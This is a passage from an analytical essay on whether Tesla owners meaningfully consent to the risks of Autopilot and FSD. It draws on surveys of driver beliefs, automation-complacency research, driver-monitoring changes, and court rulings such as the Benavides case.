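Much of the evidence about unread terms also concerns text that companies wrote to protect themselves. Eric Orts, another critic in The Regulatory Review, objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider treat this boilerplate as if it were government-required information. The NameDrop results are therefore stronger evidence against Tesla's order agreement than against a standard label that states a failure rate. Lauren Willis finds the book's evidence convincing, but she argues in her essay for the series that the deeper fault lies in a society that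 has failed to regulate the marketplace and lets firms use disclosure to take advantage of consumers.

Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, adds that some disclosures aim at quick, intuitive judgement rather than instruction, and that the book's main criticism doesn't apply to them. Bubb would test whether each disclosure works instead of presuming that all fail. A product's name also acts on intuition, and buyers usually see it long before they see a warning.

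### What names suggest

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, ran a telephone survey about the names of five Level 2 systems. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports that interviewers asked each of the 2,005 drivers about two of the names, chosen at random. They told the drivers nothing about the systems or their makers, and asked which activities would be safe while each system was on.

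According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. People asked about "Autopilot" were also more likely to think they could safely text or read a book, and 6% thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other names.

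These answers were wrong. The drivers were more willing to let go of the wheel with Autopilot than with Super Cruise, but Tesla required Autopilot users to keep their hands on the wheel. Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) found similar confusion in a survey of 1,003 adults. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* reports that 40% expected that systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT could drive the car by themselves.

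Both surveys captured first impressions, mostly from people who had never used such a system. The IIHS survey measured beliefs about the driver's duties, but not about where the systems fail. It also did not test the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The first part of that name implies more automation than "Autopilot" does, while "Supervised" partly qualifies the claim, and drivers might focus on either part.

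### What regular users believe

People who use a system every week have had more chance to correct their first impressions of it. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 200 regular users of Super Cruise, 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Tesla's Autopilot. Of these, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their system as self-driving.

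If names were the main influence, Autopilot would probably have ranked first. Super Cruise's hands-free design and advertising may matter more than the name once someone owns the car. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were both mostly male, but they differed in age. Most Super Cruise users were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot users were under 35, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the design.

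It is also unclear what "comfortable" shows. A driver may know that the law and the manual make them responsible and still feel relaxed enough to eat lunch. Many of these drivers told the researchers that they had suddenly had to take over when the system did something unexpected, so they had direct evidence that it could fail. They might have felt comfortable because they were confident they could cope with a surprise, rather than because they expected none.

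In a later survey, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), 1,260 regular users watched a video of a driver gently steering from one side of the lane to the other, then said how their own system would respond. Ford's and Nissan's systems keep helping with the steering, but General Motors' and Tesla's stop. Most users believed their system would keep helping, whether or not it did. A Tesla owner who believes this could nudge the wheel and then relax, expecting help from a function that has switched off.

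All these surveys cover highway systems in cars that people owned before 2025. Tesla's current software does far more, so the percentages don't describe owners in 2026, though they may well still be making the same underlying mistake.

### How emphasis changes belief

Surveys can't show whether advertising causes these beliefs, since people who already trust automation may choose the cars with the boldest names. An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety dealt with this problem by randomly assigning the information that participants received. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. All of them learned about the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, and the researchers hid its branding.

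Half the participants learned about a system called "AutonoDrive", in materials that stressed its abilities and the driver's convenience. The others learned about "DriveAssist", in materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. In each group, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third saw a demonstration on the road. Both versions were accurate and contained all the important safety information. The participants answered questions, drove about 31 miles on a Maryland highway, and then answered many of the same questions again.

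Nearly everyone understood that they had to pay continuous attention. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the car could detect and avoid vehicles at its sides, although every version of the materials stated that it could not. The AutonoDrive group also said they were more willing to do distracting things, such as talk on a phone.

The groups also drove differently. A summary by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) reports that the AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. They were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. At the road's speed limit of 60 mph, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds.

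Driving the car did not correct the mistakes. Many of the differences between the groups remained after the drive, and some grew. Participants generally became more confident, in some cases about situations the system couldn't handle. In half an hour on a good highway, they saw plenty of evidence that the system worked but learned almost nothing about its limits.

The experiment had only about 15 people for each combination of name and training, and it lasted a single session. It changed the name and the emphasis together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the name alone. Even so, it is the strongest evidence here that a company can give a complete and accurate warning and still leave people with false beliefs by emphasising something else.

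It also explains how Tesla and its critics can both find support in the research. Tesla can point out that drivers know they must pay attention, and its critics can reply that drivers overestimate the car. The studies differ in which of these beliefs they tested:

| Study | That the driver is responsible | That the feature can fail | In which situations it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh, names | Indirectly, through what seems safe to do | Not measured | Not measured |
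| Mueller and colleagues, regular users | Indirectly, through comfort with treating the car as self-driving | Indirectly, through reports of sudden takeovers | Not measured |
| IIHS, manual steering | Indirectly, through willingness to keep hands off the wheel | Not measured | One case of the system switching off |
| Singer and Jenness, emphasis | Yes | Through particular scenarios | Yes, for highway driving |

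### What experience and training can teach

Drivers do learn from the faults they encounter. Singer and Jenness review two studies by the psychologist Matthias Beggiato and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering. In the first, from 2013, 51 people each read a description that was accurate, left out the system's problems or added problems that didn't exist. They then made three simulator trips over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate whichever description they had read. Those who hadn't been told about the problems lost trust over the trips and ended with less than the other groups. A company that wants lasting trust therefore has a commercial reason to disclose its system's problems.

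The second study, from 2015, followed 15 new users through ten drives on the same real roads over two months. They did most of their learning in the first five drives, or about three and a half hours. But they tended to forget the limits taught in training if they never encountered them on the road.

Owners can probably learn FSD's common faults in a few weeks, and may relearn them reasonably quickly after an update. A warning about a rare and dangerous failure is easier to forget, because few owners will experience one.

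In a study published in 2023, Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of FSD Beta and Autopilot. The users described FSD Beta as unfinished technology that needed constant supervision, and found it stressful to stay ready for unsafe behaviour. With Autopilot, they had grown more relaxed as they gained experience. They clearly knew that FSD Beta could fail, though they had probably learned this more from its repeated mistakes than from the label. But interviews can't establish whether users knew all of its weak spots. Early testers were also unusually keen, and the software they described made mistakes far more often than later versions do.

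Training can speed up the learning, though its effects are narrow. In IIHS's second 2019 study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes and said whether its driver-assistance functions were active. Half had first received a brief explanation of the dashboard icons. Most people without the explanation struggled to tell when the car had stopped steering, while many who received it could tell.

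Even the trained volunteers often couldn't explain why the steering had stopped, so they might not have foreseen it stopping on another road. Most people in both groups were also confused when the car failed to detect a vehicle ahead that was still out of range. The study tested whether volunteers could recognize symbols on a screen soon after a lesson, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

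More vivid training can backfire. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, the people who saw a live demonstration found their training the most useful, but they also took their hands and feet off the controls for longest and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system handed back control. People who watch a demonstration in which everything goes well learn how to use the feature, but they also learn that it works.

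Reminders given when drivers need them may work better, because drivers don't have to remember them. IIHS surveyed regular users, and the vast majority of those who had received attention reminders found them helpful, though some found them annoying. These reminders prompt drivers to watch the road without specifying what to watch for. Tesla could add a short warning when the car approaches a type of junction where drivers often have to intervene. It could also add questions about such situations to the two-question quiz it gives Dutch drivers, and repeat the quiz after major updates, before drivers forget the failures they have learned about but not yet seen.

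## Whether a person can supervise as asked

A driver who knows exactly which junctions FSD handles badly must still be watching when the car reaches one. Anyone who accepts a supervised feature accepts a duty as well as a risk, and the risk depends on how well they perform the duty. The driver has to watch the road and step in when the car makes a mistake, and psychologists have doubted for decades that people can do this reliably.

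The classic explanation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. They install the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. The operator's skills fade without practice, but taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

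Some Tesla owners now use FSD for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). These owners get little practice driving without it.

### How attention fades

People watch less carefully when they are waiting for something rare. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, whose volunteers watched a pointer move around a clock face and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge infers that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than half an hour if very little happens.

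A road is much more interesting than a clock face, so half an hour isn't a firm limit for drivers. But a supervising driver is also watching for a far rarer event. If a car averages 30 mph and makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles, the driver waits about 330 hours between mistakes.

Every uneventful trip gives the driver another reason to trust the car. This leads to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, quotes an owner who sleeps while FSD drives: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

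Most drivers don't go that far, but many look away more as they get used to a system. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that by the end of the month, drivers using the system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the beginning. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on as when driving manually.

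Attention doesn't always decline so steadily. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, extended the Volvo trial to further groups. One group was no more distracted in the second fortnight than in the first, but only because it was distracted from the start. While using Pilot Assist, its members spent more than 30% of their time on other activities, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

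A 2026 experiment, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, is more encouraging. Its 45 participants looked away from the road about 20% of the time, with no significant increase over five drives. Five drives are few compared with a year of commuting, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone's attention collapses. Participants who encountered the system's limits spent more time than the others looking at the instrument display, but no less time looking away from the road.

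### How little time is left

A Level 2 system doesn't have to warn the driver that it is about to fail. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment on "silent automation failures", in which an overtaking car steers towards other vehicles without any alert. A driver who has glanced away must look back, understand what is happening, choose a response and carry it out.

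At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres per second. In an IIHS trial of Tesla's Autopilot, drivers took about three seconds on average to respond to an attention reminder, or 94 metres at that speed. They usually only had to nudge the wheel, but a real emergency also requires a decision. In *Highly automated driving*, researchers simulating a Level 3 system gave drivers eight seconds to take over after an alert, enough to travel 250 metres at that speed.

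Even a fully attentive driver may have too little time to correct a steering error. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a typical American motorway lane, has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it veers by two degrees at 70 mph, it reaches the line in about 0.8 seconds. Taking over also disrupts people's steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites a study in which drivers avoiding an obstacle were less stable after taking over from automatic steering.

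Many failures are slower, such as when a car hesitates at a roundabout or picks the wrong lane, and the driver has plenty of time to take over. Bainbridge advised matching the safeguard to the speed of the failure. If a process can fail within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

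NHTSA's investigation of FSD running red lights began with six crashes. The agency will examine whether drivers had "prior warning or adequate time" to respond, Osmonbekov reports. A separate investigation concerns crashes in poor visibility. In some of them, FSD didn't detect the problem until immediately before impact, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

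### The paradox of improvement

Better software should mean fewer crashes, but it also gives drivers less reason to watch. A simple formula shows how these effects combine, assuming that every failure the driver misses causes a crash:

crashes per mile = system failures per mile × share of failures the driver misses

The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Average distance between system failures | Share the driver misses | Average distance between crashes |
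|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 1% | 1 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 1% | 10 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 10% | 1 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 30% | 333,000 miles |
| 1 million miles | 100% | 1 million miles |

If drivers stay equally alert, software that fails a tenth as often causes a tenth as many crashes. But if they go from missing 1% of failures to missing 10%, the crash rate stays the same, and if they miss 30%, it triples. Drivers could plausibly become that much less alert, because a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would see a failure about once a year with the worse software and about once in eight years with the better one.

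Drivers' complacency can offset improvements in the software only up to a point, because drivers can't miss more than 100% of its failures. In this example, once the software fails less than once in a million miles, the car is safer than the original even if the driver is asleep. The danger is greatest before that, when the software is good enough for people to stop watching but not good enough to drive alone.

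The same calculation helps to interpret Tesla's claim that FSD V15 cut critical interventions 25-fold. The intervention count includes only the failures that drivers catch. If drivers used to miss 1% of those failures and now miss about 20%, interventions could fall 25-fold while the number of crashes stayed the same.

Nobody has published the share of FSD's failures that users miss. Tesla's rate of major collisions with FSD on urban collector roads fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that complacency hasn't yet cancelled out the improvement in the software. But it may have offset part of it. If the software's dangerous mistakes had fallen by 80% over the same period, for example, drivers would have missed nearly three times as large a share of them as before. An owner who touches "Yes" promises the same attention in either year, and probably doesn't expect to get worse at supervising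 as the car gets better. People who approve one routine request after another from a software agent face the same risk.

### Checking that the driver is watching

Carmakers monitor drivers' attention because they know it lapses. The older method measures force on the steering wheel. IIHS tested it by giving a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Over a month and more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). Nudging the wheel usually stopped the warning from escalating, and many drivers soon learned when to expect the reminders.

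A steering sensor can detect that a hand has moved the wheel, but not whether the driver has looked at the road. Bainbridge described the same weakness in plants that made operators keep a written log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A cabin camera comes closer to measuring attention because it tracks the driver's eyes and head, but it can't tell whether a person staring ahead is thinking about the traffic. Motor1's *IIHS* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave poor ratings to nearly all of 14 driver-monitoring systems, so a camera doesn't guarantee effective monitoring. Popa reports that NBC News collected 43 videos showing inattentive or sleeping Tesla drivers, and that owners have found ways to fool the camera. The videos show that the checks sometimes fail badly, but not how common this is among millions of cars.

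Lockouts penalize drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings by taking the feature away. They may deter the most flagrant misuse, but the Autopilot trial suggests that drivers who have learned to satisfy the sensor will rarely be locked out, however little they watch the road.

Tesla recalled 2 million cars in 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Since then it has made its camera better at detecting inattention but has also allowed more of it. In 2025, an FSD update made the system less sensitive to brief glances away from the road. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, called the change "much needed", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. That September, Tesla cut the time American drivers must wait for a strike to expire from a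 week to 3.5 days (Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025)).

In mid-2026, version 14.3.3 brought more precise eye tracking and better handling of eyewear, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026). But TeslaMagz reports that early users of the same version found they could look away for close to a minute in easy conditions, though it was stricter in heavy traffic. A car at 70 mph travels more than a mile in a minute. Tesletter's *Issue 412* adds that the strictness depends on the driving style the owner selects. The aggressive "Mad Max" setting produces quick warnings, while "Standard" permits long spells of phone use. These are enthusiasts' informal tests, but several outlets describe the same pattern.

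Elon Musk defended looser supervision at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, arguing that drivers already switch FSD off to send a text and then switch it back on, so they would be safer texting with it on. According to Electrek's *When Tesla’s FSD works well, it gets credit*, such statements may make it harder for Tesla to blame drivers in court. When a user asked a month later whether drivers could text with the latest version, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). Fortune notes that safety experts consider this illegal.

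Musk is probably right about drivers who would text anyway. But permission to text also applies to drivers who had been leaving their phones alone, and if enough of them start texting, the change could cause more crashes than it prevents.

Tired drivers raise a similar problem. In 2025 Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla about a function that appeared to recommend FSD to drivers presumed to be drowsy. Topka worried that it would encourage people to rely on FSD when they might be unable to supervise it. A year later, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi complained about a message reading "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (quoted in Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*). A drowsy driver might well be safer with FSD than without it until the next exit, but a better message would tell them to take that exit and rest.

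Tesla's written rule has barely changed. The October 2026 release notes, in Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics*, still tell drivers to remain attentive and not to become complacent. Drivers therefore learn a looser standard from the car than from the text. A driver who crashes 50 seconds into a glance that the camera allowed has still broken the written rule.

### Whether supervised driving may still be safer

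Whether a supervised car is more dangerous than an ordinary one depends on how the driver and software together compare with the same driver alone. People driving by themselves also text, tire and run red lights, and software can catch some of their mistakes, so imperfect supervision doesn't by itself make the car more dangerous.

Tesla owners driving manually with active safety aids have about one major collision every 2 million miles. If FSD made a mistake that would cause such a collision once every 100,000 miles, a driver supervising it would need to catch more than 95% of those mistakes to be safer than driving manually. If the mistakes came only once every million miles, catching more than half would be enough. A driver can therefore supervise rather badly and still be safer with good software.

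This may be happening, since Tesla's figures still show a roughly 1.9-fold advantage after adjustment for road type, though that comparison is flawed.

Highly automated aircraft have made flying significantly safer even though pilots monitor them imperfectly, as Madeleine Clare Elish acknowledges in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). People also deal with situations that designers never anticipated, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, calls human variability "an indispensable asset". But airline pilots have extensive training, a colleague beside them and often more time to react. Even so, when Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, 4 minutes and 20 seconds passed between the speed sensors freezing and the impact, and the three pilots failed to recover from a stall that they had enough height to escape.

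The benefit may also vary widely between drivers. Osmonbekov cites University of Iowa research in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals, possibly because of poorer vision or slower reactions. Older drivers have more to gain from software that handles signals well, but are less likely to stop it from running a red light. Tesla's averages don't show which effect is larger.

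FSD could make its owners safer, as Tesla claims, and still require more attention than many of them can sustain. In that case, to ask honestly for consent, Tesla would tell owners that they will miss some failures and that the safety figures already include other people's lapses.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a brick house. It killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. According to the sheriff's office, the driver said an automated driving system was engaged, and early coverage treated the crash as a possible failure of Tesla's software.

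The car's data was evidence against that explanation. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where through traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

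The Next Web reports that the driver told police he had passed out, but that investigators found searches on his phone including "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family sued both him and Tesla. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and don't yet include a probable cause. Pedal data can show how far the driver pressed the pedal but not why, so a medical emergency or a mistaken press remains possible.

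On this evidence, though, people who blamed FSD were probably wrong. That mistake is easy to make when the software has "self-driving" in its name, or when the driver has an obvious reason to blame it.

### Who absorbs the blame

Elish describes the opposite mistake, which is to blame a human operator for a failure over which they had limited control. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside, while the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

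One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car, a Volvo, that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian properly, and Volvo's own automatic braking, which might have prevented the crash, was off while Uber's software drove. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

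The concept applies when people blame an operator out of proportion to the control the operator had, even if the operator was partly at fault. Elish accepts that this doesn't happen in every accident. In the 1980s, for example, software errors caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and people blamed the manufacturer.

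On the present evidence, the Katy case doesn't fit the concept. The driver's foot overrode the software, so he had more control than FSD did, and people suspected the technology first. The concept fits much better if FSD swerves at 70 mph and an attentive driver has less than a second to correct it. Tesla's terms make that driver responsible "at all times", even when no one could have reacted in time.

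A driver who is reading a phone when the car fails is a harder case. They chose to look away and deserve some blame. But Tesla decided how long drivers could look away before the camera system responded, and decades of research had already shown that people's attention would drift. In *Benavides*, the driver's inattention strikes became part of the dispute over how to divide the blame.

Elish adds that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Drivers who have accepted a duty to watch the road at all times are especially likely to believe this. After a crash, they may blame themselves for missing a failure nobody could have caught and never ask a lawyer whether the car was defective.

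## What courts have made of the driver's acceptance

Some injured drivers and families have sued Tesla despite the terms the owners accepted. Two California juries heard injury claims about Autopilot in 2023, and both found for the company. In 2025 a federal jury in Florida assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a crash whose driver had admitted he was responsible for the car. The results differ partly because the juries decided different questions. A case may depend on whether the company warned the driver, whether the driver understood the danger, or whether the car was defective regardless of what the driver was told or understood.

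### Two verdicts for Tesla in 2023

Justine Hsu was using Autopilot on a city street near Los Angeles in 2019 when her Model S swerved into a curb. According to her lawsuit, which sought more than $3 million, the airbag broke her jaw and knocked out teeth. Tesla replied that it had told drivers in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing, finding that the airbag had performed safely and that Tesla had not intentionally concealed facts. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers the car could not drive itself and that they blamed Hsu's distraction for the crash.

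Hsu's case came closer than the others to being decided by a warning alone. But the jury did not have to decide whether she knew how Autopilot was likely to fail. A jury's verdict also sets no precedent, so later juries could weigh the same warnings differently.

The second case concerned Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph in 2019, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were severely injured. The passengers and Lee's estate argued that Autopilot had steered the car off the road, and asked for $400 million. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023 a Riverside County jury decided by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

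Tesla gave Lee the usual warnings to stay attentive, but they had little bearing on this question. If Autopilot had suddenly steered off the highway, even an attentive driver might not have had time to correct it, and if it hadn't, the warnings were irrelevant. The jury therefore did not decide whether Lee had accepted the risk, let alone whether the child in the car had.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

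George McGee drove about 100 miles from Boca Raton to the Key Largo area two or three times a week, and bought a 2019 Model S partly to help with the drive. On the night of 25 April 2019 he was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a few miles from home. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the software kept steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

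The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee's car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into the couple standing beside it. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

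Angulo and the Benavides estate sued Tesla. Much of the evidence appears in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims and expert opinions could go to trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert. Autopilot shut off, with a message on the screen, about 1.65 seconds before the crash, which is 46 metres of travel at 62 mph.

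An earlier alert might not have saved the couple. Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, noted that the car had detected a stop sign about 61 metres ahead. At McGee's speed, that was 2.2 seconds away, and drivers in the IIHS trial of Autopilot took about three seconds on average to respond to a reminder. Immediate automatic braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash or reduce its force. The two sides disagreed over whether McGee had disabled the braking by pressing the accelerator.

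Tesla's manual told drivers that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, and not to use it where pedestrians or cyclists might be present. Card Sound Road is an unlit two-lane road with cross traffic, no central divider, and people and stopped cars along its edges. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot there anyway, though it could have prevented this because its software could identify the type of road and already used that information to limit the car's speed.

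### Twenty-three strikeouts

In the three months that McGee owned the car, he received 23 strikeouts for inattention, or about one per commute. At the time, a strikeout disabled Autopilot only until the end of the drive, so McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again, which took him 2.5 minutes on average. He spent 84–91% of his driving time on Autopilot. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already received one strikeout, and one more chime would have given him another.

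Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who also testified for the plaintiffs, argued that Tesla should have suspended Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. He reasoned that McGee would then either have lost the feature or paid attention to avoid losing it. Tesla replied that a week's suspension would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether McGee would have had Autopilot that night. Bloom called this argument persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a seven-day suspension, which made it hard for the company to argue that suspensions have no effect.

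The strikeouts matter to consent because each one gave Tesla evidence that McGee wasn't supervising the car as he had agreed to. His acceptance might have been a reasonable basis for trusting him on the first day, but it was a much weaker one after 23 strikeouts.

### Knowing the duty without knowing the danger

By his own testimony, McGee understood nearly everything Tesla could have wanted him to. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he had to drive safely and stay in control at all times. He knew it was his job to notice a stop sign and that the car would not stop for one. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car.

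Tesla asked Bloom to end the case before trial by granting summary judgment. A judge may do this only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, and must read disputed evidence in that side's favour. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because Florida law doesn't require warnings about dangers that are obvious or already known to the user, and every driver knows that it is dangerous not to watch the road.

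Bloom agreed with the rule but not with Tesla's description of the danger. In her view, the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. A reasonable jury could find that this danger wasn't obvious, given Autopilot's name and Tesla's public statements about it. The jury could also find that McGee didn't know about the danger. She compared him to a captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but believes that his copilot can safely take over.

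McGee's statement that he was responsible showed that he knew his duty, but not that he knew what would happen if he neglected it for a few seconds. This is the order's most important distinction for consent. A driver who expects the car to brake for obstacles may consider a glance at the floor a small risk, while one who knows the car might not brake will probably consider it reckless.

Tesla's best reply on the facts is that McGee drove this route regularly and knew that the car wouldn't stop at the stop sign. That alone gave him a strong reason to look up before the junction. The evidence that other drivers misunderstood Autopilot was also limited. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that only 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Cummings acknowledged that she had no scientific study showing that the name or the "Autosteer Beta" message confused users.

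Bloom decided only that a jury could reasonably find that McGee had misunderstood the danger and that Tesla had misled him. Her order doesn't bind other courts, though judges elsewhere may find the distinction useful.

### Instructions, warnings and an unread manual

Tesla also argued that it had met any duty to warn many times over. Before McGee could use Autosteer, he had to enable it on the touchscreen, which told him to do so only if he was willing to pay close attention and take over at any time. Each time he turned it on, another message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over.

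Bloom found these messages "more akin to instructions than warnings". Under Florida law, an adequate warning must make the potential harm apparent and should mention the serious dangers of misusing the product, such as injury or death. A driver can obey or ignore an instruction such as "Keep your hands on the wheel" without learning how the car fails. An example of a warning would be "The car may not brake for a parked vehicle, and the crash could kill someone".

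The same test casts doubt on Tesla's current FSD notice, which no longer says the car may do the wrong thing at the worst time. Bloom's ruling did not concern FSD, but removing that warning made the notice more like the messages she found insufficient.

About 66 seconds before the crash, McGee received a more informative message on the screen, warning that cruise control wouldn't brake while he was pressing the accelerator. This described a specific limit, and is probably Tesla's best example of a useful on-screen warning. Bloom's discussion of the screen messages focused on those for Autosteer. The alert may not have corrected McGee's belief that the car would still avoid a collision, especially since the car had a separate emergency braking system.

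In its later motion for judgment or a new trial, Tesla (2025) objected that the plaintiffs were asking for "an additional warning to follow its warnings". This is a fair objection to adding "or you may crash" after "watch the road". It is a weaker objection to telling drivers that the car may ignore a vehicle parked outside its lane, because drivers can't infer that from an instruction to pay attention.

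Tesla warned in the manual, which McGee had never read, that its cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, particularly above 50 mph, and that relying on it to avoid a collision could lead to serious injury or death. Bloom thought these warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", though she did not rule on whether they were adequate.

Under Florida law, a failure-to-warn claim usually fails if the user never read the warning, because better wording would have made no difference. The claim can survive if the maker is to blame for the user's failure to read it. For example, a company may put a good warning where few users will find it, which makes the location part of the defect. Tesla supplied the manual electronically on the touchscreen, and Cummings testified that drivers would have difficulty finding its warnings there. Bloom therefore let the jury decide whether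 this explained McGee's failure to read them.

Tesla answers that McGee had never read the printed manuals for his other cars either. That makes it unlikely that a paper copy would have saved Benavides Leon, but it is a weaker answer to the idea that Tesla should have put the important warnings on the screen McGee used every day. Without the exception, companies would also have a perverse incentive, because they would get the most protection from the warnings drivers were least likely to find.

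McGee also testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the manual. The plaintiffs cited this as a sign that the text was inadequate. It could equally mean that no wording would have changed his behaviour, which would help Tesla.

### What the beta label proved

The plaintiffs also tried to use the word "beta" against Tesla. Moore concluded in his report that Tesla had let McGee take "a significant level of personal risk" by running beta software in a car. He added that beta agreements generally require testers to accept whatever goes wrong.

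Bloom excluded this opinion because Moore hadn't explained why beta software is more dangerous than a finished version, what carmakers mean by "beta", or whether Tesla had required users to accept particular consequences because the software was in beta. Cummings could still testify about the label, since Tesla had not challenged her opinion on it.

This ruling follows from the label's vagueness. If nobody can say how much riskier a beta is, the label is weak evidence that a product is defective or that a user who saw the label had accepted a known danger.

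Two of the plaintiffs' other claims failed. There was no evidence of a manufacturing defect, because McGee's car matched Tesla's design. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Benavides Leon and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. In Florida, a bystander can sue over an inadequate warning to the driver, but not for negligent misrepresentation if only the driver relied on the false statement.

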